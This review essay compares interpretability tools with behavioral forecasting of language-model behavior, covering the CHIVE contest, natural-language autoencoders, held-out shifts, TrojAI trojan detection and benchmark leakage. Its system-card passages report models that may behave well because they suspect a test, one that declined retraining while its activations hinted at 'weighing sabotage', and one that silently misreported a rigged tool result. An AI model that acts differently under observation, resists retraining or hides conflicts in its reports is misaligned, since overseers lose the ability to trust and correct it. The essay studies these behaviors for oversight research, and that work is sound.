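### Three tools and no uplift

The main forecaster was Claude Opus 4.8. In the baseline arm it saw the transcript and the claim, and gave a probability that the claim was true. In each of the other arms it could also make up to five calls to one tool:

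- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The forecaster chooses a stretch of the transcript and asks whatever it likes about it.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* writes a description of an activation in ordinary English. Each call covers up to 32 positions in the text.
- A sparse autoencoder returns the labels of the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 positions.

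Karvonen and colleagues picked these tools because they had worked in auditing games with planted objectives, like those in the AuditBench benchmark, but none of them helped here. The table gives the AUC on Gemma for Opus and for two forecasters from other companies.

| Forecaster | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
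| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The accuracy results are similar. From the transcript alone, Opus correctly judged 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones. With the natural-language autoencoder, it correctly judged 63% and 81%, so overall accuracy went from about 73.5% to about 71.5%. All three tools made Opus more inclined to answer that an edit would have no effect. This raised accuracy on false claims and lowered it on true ones, and the two effects roughly cancel.

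The researchers tried several ways to overturn the result, but none produced any uplift. They varied the number of tool calls between two and ten and the number of positions per call between 16 and 64. The change in AUC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. For short transcripts, they gave the forecaster the autoencoder's description of every position at once, so it did not have to choose positions. They rewrote the prompts by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. They also restored all 4,433 claims that the filters had cut down.

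The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, including in a separate run where it reasoned in writing before answering. The baseline rose to 0.87 in that run, probably because the written reasoning helped it. The tools added nothing, even on the run's 933 claims where the baseline forecaster was unsure, with a probability between 25% and 75%.

Gemini's AUC fell by 0.14 with a tool that barely affected the other two forecasters. The contest measures the combined effect of the tool and the forecaster's skill in using it. None of the three forecasters benefited, which is stronger evidence against the tools than one forecaster's failure would be, but it doesn't rule out that another forecaster could use them well.

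### Why the tools did not help

Every claim in the contest links a feature of the prompt to a behavior. The tools usually described both the feature and the behavior but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues used a language model to search the natural-language autoencoder's output for any statement that the edited feature caused the behavior. It found such a statement for 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). When they searched every position in the transcript, including those the forecaster had not asked about, the rate rose only to 1.2%.

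Weaker clues were common. A second judge, which did not know which claims were true, found some supporting clue for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. The clues were informative, with an AUC of 0.60 on their own, but the transcript alone gave 0.77 on the same claims, and adding the clues improved that by 0.001. Zhong and colleagues' bound describes this situation, in which a tool provides real information that the forecaster already has from another source. The judges were language models, and Karvonen and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory.

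A reading can help or mislead a forecaster, and in one earlier run it helped. A user asked Gemma for a small model to build a chatbot with, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text. The forecaster had to predict whether Gemma would change its answer if the prompt said that the chatbot must reply in natural language. From the transcript, it estimated a 50% chance. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that write text from models that only encode it, so the forecaster correctly lowered its estimate to 25%.

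In the other case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, although the user had not named a channel. It entered "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as a default value for a different tool. Changing that default removed the behavior. The forecaster had given this outcome a 56% chance based on the transcript, but the estimate fell to 32% with the autoencoder's description, which said Gemma was listing famous streamers, of whom xQc is one. The description was reasonable and may have been accurate, but it suggested the wrong cause.

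Defenders often say these tools are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which people can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behavior. They described each behavior, without the cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Four cases are very few, and people who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions. Still, if a language model can usually name the right cause within a few guesses, the harder job is picking it out from the others, which is what the contest tests.

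### Training a forecaster on past experiments

CHIVE's experiments can also train a forecaster. Karvonen and colleagues showed a target model its own transcript with one claim about an edit, and trained it to answer yes or no. They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims that Opus had investigated. They trained the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368 claims from its own investigations, so its improvement could not come from copying a stronger model.

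Both models then predicted new claims much better than before training. Their AUC was within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's when it read the same transcripts, both on WildChat and on PETRI scenarios, which were not used in training. In PETRI, one model steers another through situations relevant to alignment.

The researchers also tested the trained models on a different task. They added a hint to a question, such as the user's opinion or a claim that a Stanford professor favored one answer, and asked the model whether it would have answered differently without the hint. The correct answer was yes in half of the 300 cases for each row below. The accuracies follow from how often each forecaster answered yes.

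| Target model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, suggested exam answer | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, suggested exam answer | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Training helped in every row, but by very different amounts. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes to nearly everything and Qwen3.5-397B answered no to nearly everything. After training, the larger model still answered yes too rarely. It identified only 11% of the cases where the user's opinion had influenced its answer, but it never answered yes incorrectly, so its accuracy understates how well it could distinguish the cases.

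Training models to give open-ended explanations of their behavior worked less well. The explanations were specific and confident but often wrong, so they helped weak forecasters and hurt strong ones.

A model that predicts itself might have some access to its own workings that other models lack. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then repeated the exercise with claims about Llama. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Training a model to predict itself uses its weights, so someone could argue that this is an interpretability method. Training a different model only on records of the target's behavior is clearly a behavioral method, and it predicted the target equally well.

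Other studies disagree about whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage and suggests that the forecaster's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is predicting itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) did find an advantage. After both models were trained on the same task, Qwen3-8B predicted how activation patching and removing parts of its input would affect it better than Llama-3.1-8B did. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) also found that a model explained its own behavior better than an external explainer did. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs. The effect may be fragile, or a model may first need to learn how it generally behaves before any private signal can help, which would take more data on varied claims than on a single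 type of hint.

### How strong the behavioral baseline should be

The transcript-only baseline in CHIVE is weak for a behavioral method. The forecaster reads a single response, has no record of how the target model reacted to other edits, and can't run the model. Forecasters with interpretability tools got the same transcript plus five calls to the target's internals, so they had more access. This makes the null result more convincing. But if a tool had won by a few points, the contest could not have shown that studying internals helps more than using the same resources to study behavior, because the baseline forecaster was given no such resources.

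A stronger baseline would combine a capable reader with experience of the target model. In CHIVE, Opus was capable but had no training on the target, and an 8-billion-parameter model with that training roughly caught up with it. On the full, unfiltered set of claims, the trained models passed Opus by 0.015 and 0.033 in AUC. Most of that gain came from claims with vague mechanisms, where the trained Qwen3.5-397B scored 0.852 and Opus 0.811. A forecaster as capable as Opus that had also studied thousands of experiments on the target might do better than either.

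The investigations used to train Qwen3-8B cost about $26,000. An interpretability team given the same data could use it to train better tools, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest. A contest that gives the data to only one side would mostly measure the value of that data.

The research organization Transluce wants to train such forecasters on a far larger scale. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes a model that learns to predict the results of experiments on one "subject model". Each experiment is a short program. One might give the subject model a set of tasks with and without a label marking them as a safety evaluation, have a judge rate the answers from 0 to 10, and report whether the answers to unlabeled tasks scored at least 1.5 points higher. Running the program supplies the correct answer, so the training data needs no human labels. The trained model could then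 work backward and propose the kinds of task on which the subject model underperforms when told it is being tested.

Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* sets a target of about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each, or roughly a billion training examples. A language model would write the programs from experiments described in published papers. Transluce plans to start with single tasks and about 10,000 examples, and to scale up only if the early stages work. This is still a plan, and the nearest evidence that it could succeed is CHIVE's training results, which used tens of thousands of examples. Transluce also warns that unnatural inputs in the training data could lead to poor inferences, which matters for any forecast about a new situation.

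Some of the planned programs read or alter the subject model's activations, and some retrain it, so the resulting forecaster would not be purely behavioral. It could still allow a cleaner comparison than most contests. Researchers could train one copy of the forecaster on experiments that use only inputs and outputs, train another on a mixture of all the experiment types that takes the same total resources, and then see which predicts better on new inputs.

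### What CHIVE leaves open

All three of CHIVE's tools read activations. Current tools may miss the link between a feature and a behavior even when it is present in the activations, or the link may not be there. In the second case, a tool would have to analyze the weights or trace the circuits connecting the two. CHIVE can't distinguish these possibilities, so its result applies to these three tools and not to interpretability methods in general.

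The ban on patching narrows the result further, because it excluded methods like Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation, which gave the best evidence in favor of internals. The tasks also differ, so the two results don't contradict each other. Huang and colleagues graded answers already given, whereas each CHIVE claim concerns one change to a prompt, and the forecaster can read the response to the original prompt.

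Nobody knows the highest score a forecaster could reach on CHIVE's claims, since some edits may have effects that can't be predicted without trying them. If 0.81 were already near the maximum, even an excellent tool could not have shown uplift. The trained Qwen models are some evidence that higher scores are possible, because they beat Opus on the vaguer claims and so must have learned something from the transcripts that Opus missed. But they won by small margins, and on target models other than Gemma.

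In a comment on the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, co-author Samuel Marks calls the study a fair test in which interpretability tools could plausibly have helped, and says the result lowered his estimate of their usefulness and reliability. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and included *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. Moving the show from first in the list to last cut this to 4, though its fame had seemed to explain the choice. A tool could have flagged the position in the list as unusually important to the model. But Marks notes that CHIVE only includes behavior whose cause someone can find by editing the prompt, which suits behavioral methods, and he is more hopeful about interpretability where no such edit is practical.

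## The case that contests with known answers test the wrong thing

A contest can be fair to both sides and still ask the wrong questions. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Scoring a forecast requires a known answer, which usually comes from running the model.
2. Anyone who can run the model on the new input can do that instead of asking for a forecast.
3. Developers need interpretability most for questions that running the model can't answer, such as whether it privately recognized a test.
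4. Contests leave those questions out, so their results say little about how well a method answers them.

Karvonen and colleagues, who built CHIVE, largely accept the first three steps and acknowledge that doing well on their own contest has no direct use, but they reject the fourth step.

### What developers ask when nobody can check

The examples they cite come from system cards, Anthropic's reports on tests of its new Claude models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 includes a transcript in which someone had already written the start of the model's reply, so that it seemed to be reading aloud from a fictitious "breach manual". The model carried on briefly, then acknowledged that it had produced harmful content and declined to continue. It never mentioned a test, but a natural-language autoencoder described the model's activations with phrases such as "you may be testing whether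 I'll produce this".

A developer would want to know whether the model saw the exchange as a test, and whether that was why it refused. If so, the refusal is weak evidence of how it would respond to a real attacker. Anthropic concludes that the example can't show whether this suspicion contributed to the refusal. Editing the prompt might not settle the question either, since an edit that makes the exchange look less like a test may also change how harmful the request looks.

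In another transcript, an automated investigator asked the model to consent to retraining. The model calmly declined and promised not to sabotage anything, but the autoencoder's output included "weighing sabotage". Anthropic warns that because the conversation was about the model's autonomy, the tool might produce such phrases even if the model was not considering sabotage.

Without a known answer, it is hard to tell which tool to believe. Anthropic measured Mythos 5's awareness of being tested with probes, with the autoencoder, and by asking the model afterward. The three measures correlated only weakly, which could mean that they capture different aspects of awareness or that some are noisy or wrong.

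Researchers can still test some consequences of a claim about what a model privately believes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) compared tests with real use and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. They also *steered* Claude Opus 4.6 by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations associated with being tested. Signs of test awareness in the autoencoder's output generally rose and fell as expected. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. These percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested. On a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the autoencoder's output showed signs of awareness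 less often than the model openly expressed it.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* examines whether awareness of being tested changes behavior. Researchers gave the model 100 scenarios with an opportunity to misbehave. It never did, and it voiced suspicion of a test more than 80% of the time. They then subtracted directions linked to tests or fiction from its activations, and for some directions it misbehaved in up to 8–9% of scenarios. Ten random features, subtracted at the same strength as the sparse-autoencoder features, produced no misbehavior. This suggests that awareness was part of the reason for the good behavior, but Anthropic can't rule out that a direction also represents ethical conduct, so that subtracting it weakens both. The same treatment produced no misbehavior in a separate set of scenarios about financial crime. For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports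 that internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behavior so far.

The third step of the argument is therefore too strong. Nobody can observe the belief itself, but a claim about it often implies something that an experiment can check. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "El doctor". The translation is valid, so it doesn't reveal whether the model assumed the doctor was a man because of the profession. Suppose that in the training data every doctor was male and every man was a doctor. A neuron that drives the masculine word could then represent either "doctor" or "male". These two readings imply different neuron activity on sentences about female doctors and male nurses, so a contest can score a claim about the model's reasons by testing it on those new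 inputs.

### The reply that a proxy is the best available evidence

Karvonen and colleagues reply to the fourth step that researchers should build a proxy for the hard cases, which have no answer key. The proxy is a contest with known answers in which, as in the real cases, a model did something unusual and someone wants to know why. If a tool improves forecasts in this contest, people have more reason to trust it where they can't check the answer, while a failure to improve them is a bad sign for cases where the cause is harder to find.

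The reply assumes that the causes people can test by editing a prompt resemble the causes they use interpretability to find, which Karvonen and colleagues call the main caveat. They are somewhat optimistic because many of CHIVE's cases depend on how the model interprets its input. For example, when Gemma had to write an introduction for the tabloid headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", it produced a story about the actor's secret charity. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the charity. Gemma had apparently taken "gave the crew" to mean a donation, and an interpretability tool should find this kind of hidden interpretation of an ambiguous phrase. But the autoencoder's description at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, and when the forecaster was given that description, its estimate that the edit would matter fell from 34% to 20%.

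The reply also assumes, more doubtfully, that a tool that adds nothing in the proxy would add nothing in the hard cases. In CHIVE the forecaster can read the cause in the prompt, so the transcript alone supports good forecasts and a tool has less to add. But a model's suspicion that it is being tested may leave no trace in the transcript. The transcript-only baseline would then be much weaker, so the same tool could be useful.

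However, the baseline's strength doesn't explain why the autoencoder almost never connected a cause to a behavior, even when its output described both. That failure is directly relevant to claims such as "the model refused because it suspected a test", but much less relevant to the claim that the model represented the exchange as a test. Anthropic makes the same distinction in the Mythos 5 system card, where it treats the autoencoder's output as evidence that the model associates a situation with a concept, but not as evidence that the model is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

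A different proxy would suit claims about what a model represents. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a tool can recover knowledge that a model can't or won't state when asked. One task uses English essays by native speakers of nine languages. The researchers know each writer's native language and ask Qwen3-8B to name it from the essay, using 32 phrasings of the question. If every phrasing fails but the autoencoder's descriptions reveal the language, the tool has recovered information that the questions did not. A writer's native language is simpler than whether a model suspects a test, but this design comes closer to the hard case than CHIVE does, and it includes a behavioral baseline.

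Success on a proxy would also justify less trust than the reply suggests, because a tool can improve forecasts while many of its individual statements are false. In a natural-language autoencoder, one network describes each activation in words and a second reconstructs the activation from that description, and training rewards a close match. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting behavior but also adds more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, found that the rate of false claims about the text was substantial but roughly flat during training. A system card usually relies on a few descriptions of one transcript, and those could be false even if the tool has a good average score in a contest.

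A close match between the original and rebuilt activations does not show that an explanation is true, so it cannot replace a check against known answers. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an autoencoder whose training began with implausible statements rebuilt activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explains that a good match requires only that the text contain enough information to rebuild the activation. In an artificial setting with exact known answers, pairs of networks developed private codes, in which the match depended on false wording. The known answers made this problem detectable, which is a good argument for proxies even if their results carry over imperfectly.

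### Generating hypotheses and choosing among them

A second form of the objection is that interpretability tools are for suggesting explanations, so a contest that asks forecasters to judge a given explanation tests the wrong skill. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue this from their experience auditing new models. Investigators often begin with only a vague idea of why a model did something and don't know what to ask, whereas an autoencoder can describe an activation without being given a question. A detail that appears in its description unprompted is also better evidence than an answer to a direct question, because a tool that has to answer "Does the model think the user is Russian?" may produce a yes just because it is plausible.

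Their paper contains four cases that Karvonen and colleagues later examined:

- **Language switching.** An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The researchers suspected training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language, and they later found such examples.
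- **Misreported tool result.** The model had to do a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect an output, supported this.
- **Planning in poetry.** Given a line ending in "grab it", the model seemed to plan the rhyme "rabbit" before starting the next line. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, and steering the model with the difference between the two rebuilt activations, changed the rhyme about half the time.
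- **Answer thrashing.** The model kept writing a wrong answer, such as 48, although its own working gave 24. The proposed cause was that it had memorized the problem with a wrong answer during training.

In these four cases, older Claude models could usually name the cause from a description of the behavior alone. For each case, the table gives Karvonen and colleagues' results as the number of attempts, out of ten, in which the published cause was a model's first guess or among its first three. Both models' training data predates the paper.

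| Case | Opus 4.1, first | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Misreported tool result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planning in poetry | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The results weaken the claim that the tool produced ideas nobody would otherwise have had. The paper weakens it further by reporting that two of the four ideas predated the tool's use: earlier researchers had found the rhyme planning in Claude Haiku 3.5, and the Opus 4.6 team had suspected memorized wrong answers before it used the autoencoder. The guessing models might also have been trained on text about the earlier poetry finding, so their scores on that case are hard to interpret.

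Language switching is the strongest example in the tool's favor. In 4 of 10 attempts, Opus 4.5's first three guesses did not include the cause, and the researchers find it hard to imagine what question would have led them to the early signs of Russian. But the descriptions also helped to choose between explanations. The word "vodka" was an obvious possible cause, but the early mentions of Russian counted against it. The researchers then replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

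Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to find a roughly correct explanation of a surprising behavior, though four cases can't establish this. They still think generating hypotheses is valuable for other work, such as scanning many transcripts for anything unusual or working out what someone has trained into a model.

The two forms of the objection are hard to reconcile. A defender who values interpretability because nothing else can check its output can't also excuse its errors on the grounds that other methods will check the hypotheses, so they have to choose one argument for each use. If other methods can check the hypotheses, a list of good guesses is useful and a contest can score it. If they can't, the tool has to identify the right explanation by itself, which makes its record on cases with known answers highly relevant.

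### How a contest could score hypotheses

To compare how well the two arms generate hypotheses, organizers could show both the same unusual behaviors and give them equal budgets. Each arm would submit a limited number of explanations per behavior, say ten, so that neither could win by listing everything. Each explanation would have to predict what happens on other inputs. "Gemma misstates a function's range when the parameter names suggest a range" qualifies because organizers can write new functions, swap the names, and count the errors. They could use CHIVE's threshold to decide whether a claim counts as true. Testing on new functions would eliminate explanations that fit only the original script. A judge who doesn't know which arm wrote each explanation would merge duplicates.

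Let *T* be the set of distinct explanations from the arm with the interpretability tool that pass, and *B* the set from the behavioral arm. The simplest score is the difference in their sizes, |*T*| − |*B*|. But a tool might find different explanations without finding more, so organizers should also count the explanations in *T* that are missing from *B*. If each arm has four that pass and they share three, the difference is zero, even though the tool's arm found one that the other missed. That could easily be luck, since two runs of the same behavioral forecaster would also produce somewhat different lists. A second behavioral run shows how many new explanations to expect by chance.

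Organizers could also let the behavioral arm continue to 100 guesses and record where the tool's discoveries appear on its list. If the tool's first guess is the behavioral arm's 60th, the tool saved 59 tests. In CHIVE, each experiment costs roughly 6 to 10 cents in model fees, so the tool would save only about $4 to $6. The saving would be large if each test meant searching the training data or retraining a model, as it might for language switching. A contest restricted to prompt edits would therefore undervalue a tool that is good at suggesting causes in training.

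The choice of what to count can also change the winner. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model with a planted objective, identify the root cause of its odd behaviors, and list as many of those behaviors as they could. Without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder found the root cause in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without it. But the agents with the autoencoder did not list significantly more behaviors, so a contest that counted only behaviors would have shown no clear benefit from the tool.

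## Choosing a shift that no contestant has seen or tuned on

Whether a contest scores forecasts or hypotheses, its result depends on how unfamiliar the test cases are. Experiments so far have differed a lot in this. *Pando* tested forecasters on more decisions of a kind they had already seen, while Li and colleagues used strings like ")(", which were of a kind missing from the training data.

### Four grades of "unseen"

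Test cases can be new in four ways. The table gives an example of each and the use that accurate forecasts would justify.

| What is new | Example | What accurate forecasts would justify |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs, but not their kind | 90 more decisions by a *Pando* model | Relying on the method for more inputs like these |
| The kind of input | Strings like ")(", or stories with Chinese names | Relying on it after similar changes to the inputs |
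| The environment | A CoinRun level with an end wall that the agent can pass through | Relying on it when the model's actions have new consequences |
| The target model | Parenthesis networks held out of the analysis | Using it on a similar model before anyone has tested that model |

A model's behavior is usually harder to forecast in a new environment than on a new kind of input, because the model's own actions determine what it encounters next. One unexpected action can put it in a situation the forecaster never considered.

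A contest can combine a new target model with any of the other changes, and some new models differ much more than others from those the contestants have seen. Li and colleagues' forecasts from attention heads did worse on networks with new training settings than on those with familiar ones. TrojAI, a program run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, provides a much larger example. Teams wrote programs that inspect a neural network and estimate whether someone has planted a *trojan* in it, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report that the evaluators built 19,264 networks, about half of them with trojans, and tested the programs on networks that the teams had never seen. Several teams did well on image classifiers, but a technique that worked on images often failed on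 language, and adapting it took significant work. Success on unseen networks of one type is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another type.

Results can vary widely even within one grade. In a 2022 round on image classifiers, some triggers were color filters and others were small colored shapes. The better detection programs were over 20% less accurate on trojaned networks that had no filter triggers. A single average would have hidden this difference, so organizers should report results for each type of change.

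A shift can also be new to the target model but familiar to the contestants. A *held-out shift* is one that no contestant has seen, sampled from or tuned a method on. Neither Li and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues used a held-out shift, because both groups chose the shifts themselves.

Contestants gain an advantage from seeing the altered inputs, even without the model's responses. They could check whether a probe still gives sensible readings on those inputs and adjust it if not. Machine-learning researchers call training with unlabeled examples from the test conditions *domain adaptation*, and treat it as separate from, and easier than, *domain generalization*, which doesn't allow such examples. Contestants need the inputs to make their forecasts, but organizers can withhold them until the methods are final.

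### How a shift leaks

Tuning is the easiest form of data leakage to miss. An interpretability method has many settings, such as the layer a probe reads, the feature it tracks, and the threshold above which a reading counts (for example, Li and colleagues' 80% cutoff for hierarchical heads). If a researcher tries several thresholds on the shifted cases and keeps the best, they have fitted the method to those cases, even if nobody trained a network on them.

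Training a tool on the shifted kind of text also exposes it to the shift. Lee and colleagues point out that the concepts a sparse autoencoder recovers depend on the text used to train it. Organizers therefore need to ask what each tool was trained on as well as how its users tuned it.

A public benchmark makes a poor held-out shift because contestants may have worked with it for years. A language-model forecaster may have trained on the questions and on papers describing how other models answered them. Training on similar material can also raise a contestant's score. Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

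Each leaderboard score gives contestants a little information about the hidden test. A contestant who submits a method, changes the layer, resubmits and keeps the higher-scoring version is tuning on the test, even without seeing any of its items.

Finally, contestants may already know the result when they choose the shift. Someone might try a tool on five shifts and report only the one where it worked. Someone might also innocently pick a shift because they remember the model doing something interesting on it.

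### What selection does to a score

Suppose that 20 methods are useless and each guesses at random on 100 yes-or-no questions. The standard error of each method's accuracy is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or five percentage points. The best of 20 independent scores lies, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the apparent winner will be right about

50% + 1.87 × 5% ≈ 59%

of the time. If each method has a 5% chance of passing a significance test by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 passes. On another 100 questions, the winner's expected accuracy is 50% again.

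The best of 20 methods can score well by luck, whether the methods come from 20 teams or from one researcher trying 20 versions of a probe. The effect is smaller for versions of one probe because they tend to make the same mistakes. A larger test reduces it more. With 1,000 questions, the best of 20 useless methods would average about 53%.

Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions in the period before it released Llama 4. The researchers used simulations and models of their own to show that choosing the best score in this way inflates a company's rating.

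### Why new questions are not enough

New questions will expose a winner that was merely lucky, but not one tuned to a particular shift. Researchers in domain generalization learned this in 2020. They train an image classifier on several *domains*, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and test it on another, such as sketches. New algorithms appeared every year, and many papers either did not explain how they had chosen the algorithm's settings or chose them using methods that had been little studied.

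*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares nine algorithms on seven datasets under identical conditions. The researchers tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and test domain, then picked the best combination by each of three rules. The table compares ordinary training, which minimizes the average error on all training data, with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that predict the label the same way in every training domain. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which the link between a digit's color and its label differs between domains. The figures are percentages of correct answers on the test domains.

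| Data used to choose settings | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, IRM | All seven datasets, ordinary | All seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare images from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Spare images from the test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

With settings chosen on the training domains, IRM and ordinary training tie on Colored MNIST, and ordinary training is slightly ahead overall. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM leads by almost 12 points on Colored MNIST and is slightly ahead overall. A paper that reported only the test-domain results could have presented IRM as a large improvement over ordinary training.

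The images used to choose the settings were separate from those used for the final score, so luck on particular images can't explain IRM's gain of 18 points. The chosen settings were better for that domain, but only someone with labeled data from it could have found them. Similarly, if a contestant had tuned a threshold on strings like ")(", organizers would not detect it by testing on new strings of the same kind. They have to hold out the kind of change as well as the individual items.

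Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. A prediction contest could apply this by having each arm submit its tool along with its procedure for picking layers, features and thresholds.

### Keeping the shift held out

The simplest safeguard is to let contestants choose settings using only familiar data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses this rule to avoid leaks but suggests that it is probably not the best one, because performance on familiar data can be a poor predictor of performance after a shift. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, this rule would often have selected the weaker method.

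Organizers could instead provide several practice shifts with known outcomes and test on a different one. This matches the middle row of the table, which has the lowest scores, especially on Colored MNIST. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that this approach assumes the practice and test domains come from the same wider population. If the practice shifts are all rewordings and the final one gives the model new tools, practice may not help much.

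A second safeguard is to limit how often contestants can learn their score. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on the test domain, they allowed 20 queries per algorithm and required every network to train for the same number of steps. But 20 queries on a 100-question test can still add nine points by luck, so the limit has to depend on the size of the test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention adding random noise to each reported score, which makes small improvements harder to detect and exploit. For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing every score, including those of private versions, and capping the number of versions a company can test at once, for example at three.

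The strongest protection is a sealed final test, run only once on each method. TrojAI had much of what such a test needs. Teams submitted finished programs, and the evaluators ran them without internet access on hidden networks. Reese and colleagues explain that teams given the hidden networks could have solved cases by hand, and TrojAI was meant to test automated tools. Each program also had to be able to retrain itself on a new set of similar networks, which comes close to submitting the tuning procedure with the tool. Teams could submit only at limited intervals, and most rounds had a holdout set in addition to the training and test sets.

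Sealed tests take more resources as target models grow. TrojAI's rounds on large language models had no holdout set, and one had only 12 test networks. With 12 yes-or-no cases, the standard error of accuracy for a program that guesses at random is about 14 percentage points, so the best of 20 such programs would score about 77% on average.

Drawing the shift at random prevents anyone from picking a convenient one. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, entrants write programs that forecast whether an AI system will answer a question correctly, without running the system on it. The organizers randomly divided candidate benchmarks into a training pool and a hidden test pool before they prepared the data. Programs receive a description of the system and the text of the question but not the system's internals, so the contest compares only behavioral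 methods. Code submissions close on 20 November 2026, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*.

During development, the organizers score each submission on a new sample of the hidden data, and at the end they score all teams on the same sample. Drawing new samples makes it harder to benefit from luck on particular questions. It protects less against tuning to the hidden benchmarks themselves, because the development and final scores come from the same pool of data.

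The competition's most useful idea for other contests is to measure how forecasts change as a shift becomes familiar. Each program forecasts six times, after seeing the system's results on 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 other questions from the same benchmark. An interpretability tool might improve forecasts when the program has seen no results but add nothing once it has seen 15. Such a tool would be valuable only where even 15 trials were too dangerous or expensive.

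### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) is a competition in which AI systems solve new olympiad-level problems. In a spin-off, entrants predict whether a model that solved a problem will still solve changed versions of it. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) accepted the spin-off for the same competition track as the Stanford contest. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) defines each test case by a problem *X*, a model *M* that solves it, and a type of change Δ. The correct answer is 0 if *M* gets most of the changed versions wrong and 1 otherwise.

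To produce the changed versions, mathematicians write each solution as a short program. In one problem, the solver must find the length of a certain segment from the three sides of a triangle. The program calculates the answer for any suitable side lengths, so the organizers can generate as many versions as they like. They can also reword the problem, rename its variables, move it to a different subject, add typos or irrelevant facts, or remove a premise so that it has no solution. Such changes can greatly lower even strong models' accuracy. In examples from Štefánik and colleagues, rewording one problem cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and adding typos to another cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%.

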